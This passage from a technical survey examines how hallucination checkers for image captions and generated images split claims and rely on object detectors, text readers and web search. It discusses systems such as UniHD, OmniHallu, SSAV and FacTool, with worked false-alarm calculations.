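Dependencies therefore strongly affect individual verdicts but hardly change how images are ranked. Part of the gain in agreement probably comes from a shared convention, since the annotators had instructions to mark a question as invalid when its object was missing.

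The rule for dependent claims also determines how serious an error appears. Suppose the prompt is "a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors" and the generator draws the doors correctly but omits the motorcycle. A splitter might extract five claims: there is a motorcycle, it is blue, there are doors, their paint is chipped, and the motorcycle is parked by them. The hallucination rate is 60% (three of five) if the two claims that depend on the motorcycle count as false, but 33% (one of three) if the checker drops them.

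UniHD has no such graph, and one would be difficult to add because its tools run in parallel. The question "What color is the motorcycle?" is sent before the object detector has returned a result for the motorcycle. This wording can lead to a colour as the answer even if there is no motorcycle. The judge receives both results later and can discount the colour, but it has to detect the conflict without help.

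Errors in captions also depend on each other, because a model generates each word from the words before it. One invented object can therefore lead to invented attributes and relations. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda et al., 2025), which presents a system for locating and correcting errors in captions, gives the example of a model that mentions apples in its first sentence although the image contains none. The model may then describe where these apples are relative to other objects.

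Wada and colleagues take this pattern from earlier research and build it into their synthetic training data, so they don't measure how often it occurs in real captions. Their results do give it some indirect support. The detector's F1 fell from 45.2 to 37.9 when they removed from the training data errors with few links to other errors, which by their account left more of the errors independent. But a milder form of random removal than their usual one also lowered F1, to 42.9, so more linked errors are not always better.

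### What OmniHallu loses without splitting

Yang and colleagues also ran OmniHallu without the splitting step. Macro-F1 fell by 7.9 points on image-to-text (from 82.95 to 75.02) and by 7.5 points on text-to-image (from 81.81 to 74.31). Removing the vote among several models lowered it by about 5.3 points on each task. They conclude that the quality of the splitting is the system's main bottleneck.

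The experiment shows that this pipeline needs its splitting step, but it doesn't isolate the reason. Without claims, GPT-5.2 has to judge the response as a whole, and the description of the ablation doesn't include how a response-level verdict is converted into a claim-level score. If every claim inherits the verdict, even a perfect judge would score badly. It would correctly label a caption with one false claim in four as hallucinatory, and the three true claims would then be mislabeled. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from asking for only one verdict per response. Removing the claims also changes what the tools do, since OmniHallu uses the claims to decide what to send to the object detector and what to put to a vote.

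The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about quality, because the ablation only compares splitting with not splitting. A test of quality would compare GPT-4.1's claims with human ones in an otherwise identical pipeline. Coverage is 0.96, so better splitting might add little for images. A researcher could test whether splitting helps the judge detect errors by giving it the intact caption and asking it to mark the false parts.

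### When splitting helps in text fact-checking

Researchers who check written claims have tested splitting more directly, with mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in GPT-4's performance when it judged atomic facts instead of whole claims, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting lowered accuracy on numerical claims because some sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main one. The small benefit to a strong judge of text is another reason to suspect that OmniHallu's 7.9 points partly reflect the answer format.

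Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute the mixed results to how systems pair evidence with claims. They collected 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news, split them into 1,169 sub-claims, and had annotators label each sub-claim and mark the passages that settled it. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims. Without splitting, its macro-F1 (here from 0 to 1) was 0.564. Splitting raised the score to 0.627 when each sub-claim came with its own passages. When the full evidence was repeated after each sub-claim instead, the score was 0.587, which was not a statistically significant gain. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting with repeated evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

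The headline gain came from a test in which the model also received the correct human label for every sub-claim. With the matched passages but no labels, its score was 0.549, slightly below the score without splitting. With labels that Qwen predicted itself, the score was 0.596, a gain of 0.03 that is smaller than the variation between runs. Matching evidence to the sub-claims is therefore not enough if the verdicts on those sub-claims are unreliable.

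Akhter and colleagues also found that a cautious labeler, which answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, did less harm than its poor accuracy would suggest. However, its results varied widely between runs. UniHD's judge cannot answer "unverified".

UniHD's judge receives one pool of evidence for all claims, which resembles the repeated-evidence arrangement. OmniHallu's experts examine each claim separately, which is closer to the matched arrangement. The text results favor OmniHallu's approach, but it is uncertain how far they apply to images. Akhter and colleagues excluded tweets with images because splitting them produced nonsense sub-claims, such as bare links.

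Splitting text as finely as possible is not always best either. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that the best number of facts per claim depended on the model verifying it. One model with 7 billion parameters, supplied with retrieved passages, was most confident on claims with two facts. They then trained a small network to decide when to stop splitting, which raised accuracy by 0.12 on average over fixed splitting methods. The verifiers had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a judge like GPT-5.2 may be much less sensitive to the size of a claim.

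### How false alarms add up

More claims also mean more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each correct claim with probability f, independently of the others. It passes a clean response of n claims only if it passes all of them, so the probability that it flags the response is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With GPT-4V, UniHD passed 77.74% of correct image-to-text claims, so f is about 0.22. For clean captions with four claims each, the formula gives 1 − 0.78⁴, so the detector would wrongly flag about 63% of them. The table applies the same calculation to both systems, but their results come from different benchmarks, so it doesn't show which is better.

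| System and direction | Correct claims passed | Clean response flagged, 2 claims | 4 claims | 8 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniHD, image-to-text | 77.74% | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| UniHD, text-to-image | 85.00% | 28% | 48% | 73% |
| OmniHallu, image-to-text | 82.72% | 32% | 53% | 78% |
| OmniHallu, text-to-image | 81.42% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

To keep false alarms on four-claim responses down to 10%, a detector would need a per-claim false-alarm rate, f, of about 0.026, roughly a ninth of UniHD's. Finer splitting makes this harder. If a splitter turns four claims into eight, f has to fall from 0.22 to about 0.12 to keep the response-level rate at 63%. Simpler claims might be easier to judge, but not necessarily by enough to lower f that much.

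A flag on a whole caption is weak evidence that the caption contains an error. UniHD detects 85.3% of hallucinatory image-to-text claims. If its errors on different claims are independent, it would flag a caption with one false claim and three correct ones about 93% of the time, compared with 63% for a caption with no false claims. In some of those 93% of cases, it would flag a correct claim instead of the false one.

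The independence assumption is doubtful for UniHD, because its judge labels all the claims about an image in one batch. If its errors cluster, fewer captions get a false alarm and the rate falls below 63%. With f = 0.22 and four claims per caption, the rate could range from 22%, if the errors always occur together, to 88%, if no caption has more than one. The value of f may also be different in clean captions, because the 77.74% includes correct claims from captions that contain hallucinations elsewhere.

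Chen and colleagues' segment-level results partly test whether errors on different claims are independent. UniHD passed 70.77% of clean image-to-text segments, so it wrongly flagged about 29%. If errors were independent, that rate would fit clean segments with about 1.4 claims each. With two claims each, the expected rate would be 40%, and the lower observed rate would suggest that errors cluster. An average of 1.4 is plausible, because each additional claim is another chance for a hallucination and clean segments therefore probably have fewer claims than average. The segment scores are compatible with independence, but they can't confirm it for whole captions, where one misreading of the image could affect several segments.

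## How reliable is the evidence from object detectors and text readers?

Some false alarms come from errors in the tools. If the object detector misses a surfboard, the judge gets evidence against a description that correctly mentions one. The detector may also label a kayak as a surfboard, which gives the judge evidence for a false claim. How often these errors occur depends on the detector, its threshold and the wording of the query.

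### Matching captions against a fixed list

An early check for object hallucinations used no detector at all. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with the objects that people have recorded for the image. It covers 80 object categories from COCO, a dataset of photographs with human captions and object labels. A list of synonyms maps words to categories, such as "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps a hot dog from counting as a dog. Besides the share of mentioned objects that are absent, CHAIR has a sentence-level score:

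CHAIRₛ = (sentences with a hallucinated object) / (all sentences).

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains why the synonyms matter. If the human caption mentions only a puppy and the model writes "dog", a literal comparison would count the dog as a hallucination. But the synonym mapping also turns both "poodle" and "chihuahua" into "dog", so a caption that mistakes one breed for the other still passes.

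CHAIR's fixed list of objects is a bigger limitation. CHAIR can flag an invented surfboard because COCO has a category for surfboards, but it misses an invented lighthouse. It also needs images that people have already labelled, so it can't check a new photograph.

The labels contain errors too. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-examined 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma answered that an object was present but COCO's labels implied that it was absent. The object was present in 35 cases (25.5%), and another 31 were ambiguous. *DASH* also searched a web-scale image collection for pictures that cause models to report absent objects. PaliGemma reported an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees, but the most similar COCO images didn't trigger these errors. A benchmark can therefore include an object category but lack the images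 that cause models to report that object when it is absent.

### How an open-vocabulary detector scores a region

Grounding DINO, which UniHD uses, is an open-set (also called open-vocabulary) detector. It converts the image and the query into numerical representations, proposes several hundred candidate boxes, and gives each box a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each word in the query. It then removes boxes whose highest score is below the box threshold, and uses a separate text threshold to choose which words become a box's label.

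Here is an invented example for the query "man.motorcycle", with UniHD's default box threshold of 0.35.

| Candidate region | Score for "man" | Score for "motorcycle" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0.04 | A box labelled "man" |
| Centre | 0.05 | 0.41 | A box labelled "motorcycle" |
| Right, half hidden | 0.03 | 0.31 | Nothing |

If the region on the right is a second motorcycle, the detector has missed it. A threshold of 0.30 would recover it but would also accept other low-scoring candidates, some of which aren't motorcycles.

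A detection score measures how well one region matches one phrase, so the score of 0.41 doesn't mean there is a 41% chance of a motorcycle. It would mean that only if 41 of every 100 regions with this score contained the named object, whatever the object and however the query is worded. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that detection scores generally serve to rank candidates and are not uniformly calibrated as probabilities of presence. Background textures, neighbouring objects and overly large boxes can score highly, and with several hundred candidates, one may do so by accident.

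Some newer systems estimate presence separately. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that outlines every instance of a short noun phrase. One component estimates whether the thing is anywhere in the image, and the others estimate whether each region matches, assuming that it is. The final score is the product of the two:

score = p(present) × p(region matches | present).

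The team also trained the model on "hard negatives", phrases that are plausible for an image but wrong, like the objects that captioning models invent. Their ablations indicate that both changes improve accuracy. A separate presence score is closer to what a claim checker needs, but *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that it can suppress correct detections. With camouflaged objects, for example, another part of the model locates the object, but the low presence score keeps it out of the results.

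### Boxes for absent objects

In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 3,772 photographs that contain none of COCO's 80 objects, so every box for one of those objects is an error. Detectors often mislabel dugongs as bears, for instance. They added these photographs to COCO's 5,000 validation images and measured how much each detector's AP50 fell. AP50 is a score out of 100 that is high when correct boxes rank above incorrect ones. A box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

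| Detector | Names in the prompt | AP50 on COCO | AP50 with the added photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T, not trained on COCO | 80 COCO objects | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| | The same plus 50 for the added photographs | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| Grounding DINO-B, trained on COCO | 80 COCO objects | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| | The same plus 50 for the added photographs | 69.5 | 66.9 |

A false box lowers AP50 only if it outscores some correct ones, so these drops of three to four points aren't false-alarm rates. The photographs are also harder than average, because the team kept only those on which another detector, Co-DETR, had produced a false box scoring above 0.3.

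Listing the extra 50 names reduced the damage from the added photographs, probably because a dugong could now match "dugong" instead of "bear", but it lowered the scores on ordinary COCO images. Liu and colleagues warn that Grounding DINO may behave abnormally with the extra names, so the size of this effect is uncertain. UniHD also puts several names in one prompt, though far fewer than 130.

A higher threshold would remove some false boxes, but many have high confidence scores. YOLOv9-E, a detector with a fixed list of categories, fell from 55.6 to 50.2 on a stricter version of the score. It would have scored 54.5 without its boxes above 0.3 confidence on the added photographs, so a threshold of 0.3 would have kept the boxes that caused most of the loss.

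A more direct test is to query absent objects and count how often the detector returns a box. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) does this for robots that search their stored images for an object. It uses 100 queries for each of eight apartments, and 30% of the queries name objects that aren't there. Some of these absent objects come from other scenes in the same dataset, so they are at least indoor objects. The benchmark that accompanies SAM 3 includes hard negatives on a much larger scale, with over three million pairs of a phrase and an image or video. The choice of absent objects matters a great deal for checking captions, because a detector that never finds a giraffe in a kitchen may still find a kettle that isn't there.

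### Missed objects and wrong counts

Augustin and colleagues measured the opposite error, in which a detector misses an object that is present. They used a detector called OWLv2 to select images without a given object, discarding every image that scored above a deliberately low threshold of 0.1. For each of 380 objects, they then inspected ten of the selected images that PaliGemma had labeled as containing the object. The object was present in 5.2% of the inspected images, and 7.8% were ambiguous.

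The detector missed some mountain bikes that were tiny, but it also missed some pots and faucets in plain view. It didn't count vans and trucks as cars, and it failed to recognize plush mice and coloured eggs. Most of the errors came from a few categories, so an average error rate is too low for those categories and too high for the rest.

The 5.2% is the share of images that did contain the object, among those where the model reported it and the detector didn't. This is not a general miss rate, but it is close to what a judge needs to know when a box is missing. However, the search was designed to find images *without* the object. Most objects in an ordinary caption are really there, so a larger share of missing boxes will be the detector's mistake.

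To see how much this matters, suppose a detector misses 10% of the objects that are present and correctly returns nothing for 90% of those that are absent. Out of 1,000 claims about objects:

| Share of claims that are hallucinatory | Real objects without a box | Absent objects without a box | Missing boxes that are detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 6.5% | 94 | 59 | 62% |

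The second row uses the share of hallucinatory sentences that Saito and colleagues found in GPT-5's descriptions. The rate for claims about objects may differ, but as captioning models improve, the same detector's failure to find a described object still becomes weaker evidence of hallucination.

The best threshold also depends on whether the goal is to show that an object is present or that it is absent. Augustin and colleagues chose 0.1 because they wanted to be confident that an object was absent. UniHD uses 0.35 for both purposes, treating a box as support for a claim and the lack of one as grounds to reject it. A checker could instead use two thresholds, treating scores above 0.35 as evidence of presence, scores below 0.1 as evidence of absence, and scores in between as inconclusive.

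One missed object is enough to make a count wrong, as with the swimmers in the beach example. Yang and colleagues examined 50 misclassified samples from each of OmniHallu's tasks and found that detectors often miss small objects, but they don't report how often. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each object, independently of the others, and draws no false boxes, it counts five objects correctly 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and ten objects 60% of the time. GenEval, a benchmark that uses a detector to count objects in generated images, has the same weakness.

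### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of a query can completely change the result. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 found nothing in any tested image when the query was "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The paper attributes this to SAM 3's training on bare names, and uses names such as "aeroplane" instead. A checker that used the longer form would treat every real object as missing.

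According to *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025), open-vocabulary detectors match individual words or word fragments instead of whole captions, so a long description often produces several false boxes for its separate words. A query for "a green umbrella beside a chair" might return a box around a green towel. UniHD reduces this risk by querying the detector with object names only.

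Object names can be ambiguous too. In one dataset that Augustin and colleagues used, "glasses" means eyewear, but many of the images show drinking glasses. A detector that boxes the drinking glasses hasn't made an obvious mistake, but the box doesn't support a claim that a man is wearing glasses.

### Asking about one object in four ways

Ren and colleagues designed Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV) to make detector evidence less dependent on the wording of a single query. They reasoned that if an object is present, equivalent queries should all get strong responses from the same part of the image.

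For a claim about an umbrella, SSAV sends four queries to the detector: "umbrella", "a photo of umbrella", "an image containing umbrella" and "umbrella in the scene". It averages the highest score from each query to get the semantic score, S_sem.

It then compares the four top-scoring boxes. Two boxes are linked if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together, and the largest linked group represents the likeliest location. Three quantities describe it:

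- ρ is the share of the four queries whose boxes belong to the group.
- u is the average overlap between boxes in the group, or 0.25 if there is only one box.
- d measures how far each query's best candidate is ahead of its second-best, averaged over the group. It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear lead.

For one query with top scores s₁ and s₂, the lead is σ(logit s₁ − logit s₂), where logit s = ln(s/(1 − s)) and σ is the inverse of the logit. The spatial score and the final score are

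S_spa = ρ × u × d and S = √(S_sem × S_spa).

These invented numbers show how the method works on a beach photograph.

| Claim | Top scores for the four queries | S_sem | ρ | u | d | S_spa | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (present) | 0.40, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Surfboard (absent) | 0.45, 0.15, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
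| Chair (two present) | 0.40, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

With only the first query, the absent surfboard would outscore the umbrella. SSAV scores the umbrella higher because the other three queries for the surfboard produce weak responses and its boxes are scattered. The chairs show a weakness that Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Two queries select one chair and two select the other, so a true claim gets a low score because the image has more than one chair.

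For yes-or-no questions, SSAV adds λ(S − τ) to the model's own preference for "yes" over "no", where S is the detection score, τ is a neutral score, and λ sets the detector's weight. For captions, it deletes or neutralizes mentions of objects whose score is below a threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested SSAV on three models, using the 2022 open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT. The POPE results are averages over three image sources. POPE's absent objects are either random, common ("popular"), or often found alongside the objects in the image ("adversarial"). The last column shows the sentence-level CHAIR score for descriptions of 500 COCO images.

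| Model | POPE accuracy, random | Popular | Adversarial | CHAIRₛ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.3 → 88.5 | 84.8 → 86.6 | 79.9 → 83.1 | 49.4 → 32.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.3 → 88.1 | 71.8 → 84.6 | 67.8 → 80.8 | 60.0 → 36.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 Vicuna-13B | 76.1 → 85.8 | 70.5 → 83.7 | 64.8 → 77.2 | 32.0 → 19.4 |

The weaker models gained the most. LLaVA started above 90% on random objects and lost accuracy, which suggests that the detector's errors can outweigh its help when the model is already good. All three models are much weaker than current ones, so these gains may not carry over to newer models.

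On another test of object existence, from the MME benchmark, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 96.67% to 98.33%, and MiniGPT-4's rose from 78.33% to 98.33%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 60 questions, in which case LLaVA answered one more question correctly and MiniGPT-4 answered twelve more.

An ablation on LLaVA shows where the improvement comes from. It uses the adversarial questions from one image source, GQA.

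| Evidence added to the model's answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.73 | 80.54 |
| One query | 80.20 | 80.90 |
| Average of four queries | 80.47 | 80.43 |
| Spatial score only | 81.23 | 81.62 |
| Full SSAV | 81.97 | 81.78 |

One ordinary query provides more than half of the accuracy gain. Averaging four scores adds little and slightly lowers F1, so agreement between regions seems more useful than agreement between scores. Ren and colleagues don't report a single-query result for captions, so it is unclear how much the other three queries help there.

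They also tested whether the spatial score depends on the image. When they shuffled the scores among the adversarial POPE questions, AUROC fell from 63.3% to 50.4%, about the level of guessing. The score therefore contains information about the individual image, but with an AUROC of 63.3% it is weak evidence by itself. The full score did better on 1,531 object claims from LLaVA's captions, with an AUROC of 84.6%. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average lowered this to 81.2%, because a high score on one measure could then compensate for a low score on the other. Changing the overlap threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 made almost no difference.

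The main drawback is the loss of true statements. SSAV rejected 464 of the 1,569 object claims in LLaVA's captions. Only 373 claims were clearly hallucinatory and another 38 were ambiguous, so at least 53 of the rejected objects were in the image. The true number is probably much higher, because 164 of the 500 captions still contained a hallucinated object afterwards. If those hallucinations were all among the extracted claims, at least 217 rejections, or nearly half, were wrong. Still, SSAV did much better than randomly deleting the same number of claims, which lowered the CHAIR score only from 49.4 to 43.4.

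The weight λ has the same trade-off. On the GQA questions, a weight of 2 corrected 240 answers but made 109 correct ones wrong. Raising it to 5 reduced the net gain from 131 answers to 86, and recall fell from 84.9% to 72.1% because the model answered "no" about more objects that were present. The main experiments used weights of 3, 1 and 8 for the three models, so anyone adopting SSAV would need to choose a weight for their own model.

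SSAV's scores also depend on the choice of detector. One of its four queries begins with "a photo of", a form for which SAM 3 returned nothing. With SAM 3, even an obvious umbrella would lose a quarter of its semantic score, and ρ couldn't exceed 0.75. Agreement among the queries can't correct an error that all four share. If a detector doesn't recognize plush mice, rephrasing the query probably won't help.

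### Reading scene text

Scene-text readers make similar errors, such as missing a word, cutting it in half or confusing letters. The standard for text is stricter, though, because UniHD counts even one wrong letter as a hallucination. A single misread letter can therefore make correct text look hallucinated.

"Travel Around the World" has 20 letters. If a text reader gets each letter right 99% of the time, independently, it would report at least one wrong letter in 18% of perfectly drawn signs with this phrase (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per letter, this falls to 2%. Small differences in a reader's accuracy matter far more under this rule than if the judge only needed the gist of a sign.

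Tool errors can also hide a hallucination. Text readers are trained mostly on real words, so a reader may turn "BIRTDAY" on a generated cake into "BIRTHDAY" and hide the misspelling. UniHD's judge also looks at the image and might overrule the faulty reading, but it gets no confidence score that would show that the reading was a guess.

Text errors are common enough for the reliability of text readers to matter. Wada and colleagues found that text errors made up 12.3% of the errors in GPT-4o's captions and 8.6% of those in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's. Wrong objects and wrong numbers, which object detectors can address most directly, together made up 40% of GPT-4o's errors and 47% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

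### Human captions instead of tools

Wada and colleagues argue that object detectors and text readers are too unreliable for their task because the tools' outputs often contain errors that interfere with hallucination detection. They give no error rate where they define the task, but the false boxes and missed objects described above are consistent with their claim.

The ZINA system instead receives a human-written reference caption along with the image and the model's description. The captions come from DCI, a dataset whose descriptions cover nearly everything in each picture. This approach resembles CHAIR but uses detailed prose in place of a list of 80 object categories. A long caption can record colours, positions and lettering, which CHAIR does not check, but anything its writer overlooked or got wrong can still mislead the checker.

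This works for a benchmark, where people can write the captions in advance. But someone who asks a model to describe a new photograph doesn't have a detailed human caption. A newly generated image doesn't have one either, and its prompt describes what the user asked for, which may differ from what the image shows.

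## How are factual claims checked against outside knowledge?

Object detectors and text readers give evidence of what is in a picture, but they can't show whether Club América is an American team. To check claims like that, UniHD writes search questions, retrieves snippets and compares them with the claim. This procedure closely follows FacTool, a system from 2023.

### FacTool's five steps

Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FacTool*, wanted to check long chatbot answers, which come without a list of claims or any evidence. For general-knowledge answers, their system works as follows:

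1. ChatGPT splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words that each describe one fact, and it replaces unclear pronouns.
2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes two search queries for each claim.
3. Serper, the service that UniHD later used, sends the queries to Google.
4. The system collects the snippets, including any answer boxes that Google displays.
5. The model that wrote the queries reasons about the snippets and labels the claim true or false. If it finds an error, it also explains the error and tries to correct it.

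For other kinds of text, the team kept the same five steps but changed the tool, using Python to check arithmetic and code and Google Scholar to check citations.

The general-knowledge test used 50 ChatGPT answers containing 233 claims, 56 of them false. The reported F1 is for the true claims, which are three quarters of the set. Search raised this score from 86.61 to 89.09 with GPT-4 as the judge, but lowered it from 84.88 to 81.25 with ChatGPT. The drop does not by itself show that search made the weaker judge worse overall. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many true and false claims each system judged correctly, and from those counts the macro-F1.

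| Judge | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | Published F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 16 | 17 | 84.88 | 60.4 |
| ChatGPT with search | 43 | 47 | 81.25 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4 alone | 34 | 25 | 86.61 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4 with search | 45 | 26 | 89.09 | 80.0 |

Search helped both judges find errors, but it also nearly tripled the number of true claims that ChatGPT rejected. With search, GPT-4 caught 11 more false claims and rejected only one more true one. The queries may explain part of this difference, since each judge wrote its own.

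Chern and colleagues attribute most of ChatGPT's errors to faulty reasoning. In one case, it had good snippets but denied that the modern fortune cookie came from the United States, citing as evidence that a man in San Francisco had created it.

### What the picture shows and what is true of it

A factual claim about an image usually depends on both what the image shows and facts about the thing shown. Suppose a model writes that the phone in a photograph comes from a company based in Shenzhen, because it has identified the phone as a Huawei. A search engine can check whether Huawei is based in Shenzhen, but not whether the phone is a Huawei.

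UniHD's search prompt separates the two in the same way, so only the claim about Huawei's location gets search queries. A successful search therefore doesn't confirm the identification. If the phone is in fact a Samsung, the three claims in the prompt's example fare like this:

| Claim | Available evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows a black phone | A box from the object detector; the judge's answer about the colour | Passes, correctly |
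| Huawei manufactured the phone | Lettering on the phone, if any is visible; otherwise the judge's own recognition | Passes if the judge also takes the phone for a Huawei |
| Huawei is located in Shenzhen | Web pages about Huawei | Passes, correctly |

The search worked correctly and the verdict on the third claim is right, but a reader who wanted to know where this phone's maker is based now has a wrong answer that web evidence appears to support.

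The problem is worse if the splitter leaves both questions, who made the phone and where that company is based, in one claim, such as "The phone's maker is based in Shenzhen". The template for writing search queries includes the list of claims but not the image, so the query writer has to take the maker's name from the other claims. If the caption mentions Huawei, it will search for Huawei, and the result will support the claim whether or not the phone in the image is a Huawei.

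Searching for facts about the landmark a model names can miss errors in the name itself. How much this matters depends on whether models more often get the name or the facts wrong. For example, a model might name the landmark in a photograph correctly 80% of the time and give the right opening date for whatever landmark it has named 95% of the time. If the two are independent, and no two landmarks share a date, the date is wrong for the building in the picture in 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24% of cases. A perfect search for the named landmark's date would catch only the 5% of cases where the date is wrong for that landmark. It would miss the other 19%, about four fifths of the errors, because the date is right for the landmark named but the name is wrong.

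Checking the identification requires evidence about the particular picture. Lettering can provide it, as "DALLAS" did on the soccer player's uniform. A system can also look for records of the photograph itself. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that verified a caption about George W. Bush watching election returns with his father on November 7, 2000. The system found archival news descriptions and stock-image records that confirmed the event, date and location. This can work for press photographs, but a snapshot someone took this morning has no such records.

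### Old, conflicting and missing results

Even when the identification is right, the search results may not settle the claim, for example because they are out of date. UniHD's search prompt includes the false claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, which an article from almost any year would refute. A claim that names a former CEO as the current one is harder to refute because old articles support it. The verdict prompt has no rule about the dates of snippets, so the judge has to identify outdated pages without instructions to do so.

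Search is still better suited to checking claims about recent events than a model's memory, which stops at the end of its training data. Chern and colleagues found that FacTool with GPT-4 was especially capable on such claims. For instance, it rejected the claim that Argentina had not won the World Cup since 1986, which was true until December 2022.

Photographs add a problem of timing that didn't arise for FacTool. A caption that calls a team "the reigning world champions" may have been true when someone took the photograph and false by the time a checker looks it up. The right query depends on the date of the photograph, which the image may not show, and on whether the caption describes that day or the present.

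Sources can also disagree. FacTool gave a wrong verdict on the claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, because some snippets gave 1.33 and others 1.326. The difference is just rounding, and an instruction about how closely numbers must match would probably fix the error. Resolving a real disagreement, say between an encyclopedia and a fan page, would require deciding which source to trust, and UniHD's judge has no instructions on that either. Other claims are too vague for any source to settle, such as Chern and colleagues' example that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies.

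Sometimes a search finds nothing relevant. UniHD's written rule fails a claim only if something contradicts it, so an obscure falsehood that no web page mentions should pass. FacTool, by contrast, rejects a citation when it finds no match. It assumes that a real paper will be the first Google Scholar result for its title, and checks the citation's title, year and authors against that result. With GPT-4, this caught all 153 false citations in the test set and wrongly rejected 3 of the 33 correct ones. F1 was 95.24, compared with 36.71 for GPT-4 without the tool.

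An empty search result is stronger evidence against some claims than others. Google Scholar covers a large share of published papers, and a title is a very specific query, so a paper that doesn't appear there probably doesn't exist. The web has no comparable coverage of, for example, who painted a mural in a small town. A checker could reasonably treat an empty result as evidence of error for the paper and as no evidence either way for the mural, but a judge with only two labels has no good way to express "no evidence".

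### Adding a deepfake detector

A tool can also do harm if it tests something other than the claim being checked. Sagar and colleagues tested this with deepfake detectors, programs that look for traces of manipulation in an image's pixels. They studied misinformation, where the question is whether a picture and its text together make a true claim, but their design resembles that of a hallucination checker.

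In their system, a multimodal model chooses among tools such as web search and image analysis, and tries several sequences of tool calls. Two agents then debate the evidence, one as a skeptic and the other as a supporter, and another model gives the verdict. The team ran the system with and without a deepfake detector, whose "real" or "fake" label and confidence score went into the evidence for both stages.

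| System | F1 on MMFakeBench | F1 on DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors alone (five tested) | 0.25–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checking system | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Fact-checking system with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The added tool made the verdicts worse on both test sets. The drop on DGM4 is less certain than the one on MMFakeBench because it is small and the tables don't include the variation between runs.

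Most of the false items in MMFakeBench involve misleading text or a genuine photograph in the wrong context. A detector that labels such a photograph "real" is correct, but the label doesn't indicate whether the caption is true. The judge may still treat it as support for the caption. The confusion matrices show that the judge makes more errors in both directions when it has the detector's label.

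The detectors also make mistakes about the pixels. In one case from the study, a face swap was so smooth that the detector labelled the photograph real with high confidence. The system then cut short its own visual analysis, which might have exposed the manipulation. Both debaters cited the detector, and the final verdict was "real".

UniHD's judge faces a similar risk, since it receives tool outputs labeled as "expert model" results. The study's finding may not extend to object detectors or search engines, whose outputs bear much more directly on the claims. Still, it shows that designers can't assume extra evidence is harmless and have to test the system with and without each tool. A deepfake detector would be especially pointless for text-to-image output, because every image is synthetic.

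### Facts that a generated image must respect

In text-to-image generation, the prompt often doesn't state the fact that the picture gets wrong. For example, the prompt "a molecule of water" doesn't mention atoms, but the picture must show two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. A checker that splits this prompt into claims gets only one, that the image shows a water molecule. It then has to work out which facts the claim implies, look them up, and compare them with the picture instead of with a sentence.

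There is very little evidence on how well UniHD checks factual claims against outside knowledge. Of the 220 text-to-image prompts in MHaluBench, 18 concern facts and 2 more combine a fact with lettering. With only 20 such prompts, the result on a single prompt changes the score by five percentage points.

Other researchers have built larger tests of factual accuracy in generated images. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) introduced I-HallA, which takes its prompts from textbooks. *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts for specific things, such as a breed of dog or a model of handbag. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that describe the target without naming it.

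| Test | Size | Example | What the judge, GPT-4o, does |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-HallA | 200 prompts, 1,000 questions | Comb-pattern pottery from 8000 BCE | Answers five multiple-choice questions about each image |
| T2I-FactualBench | 3,000 prompts, 1,600 concepts | A basset hound chasing a ball | Compares shape, colour, texture and details with a reference picture |
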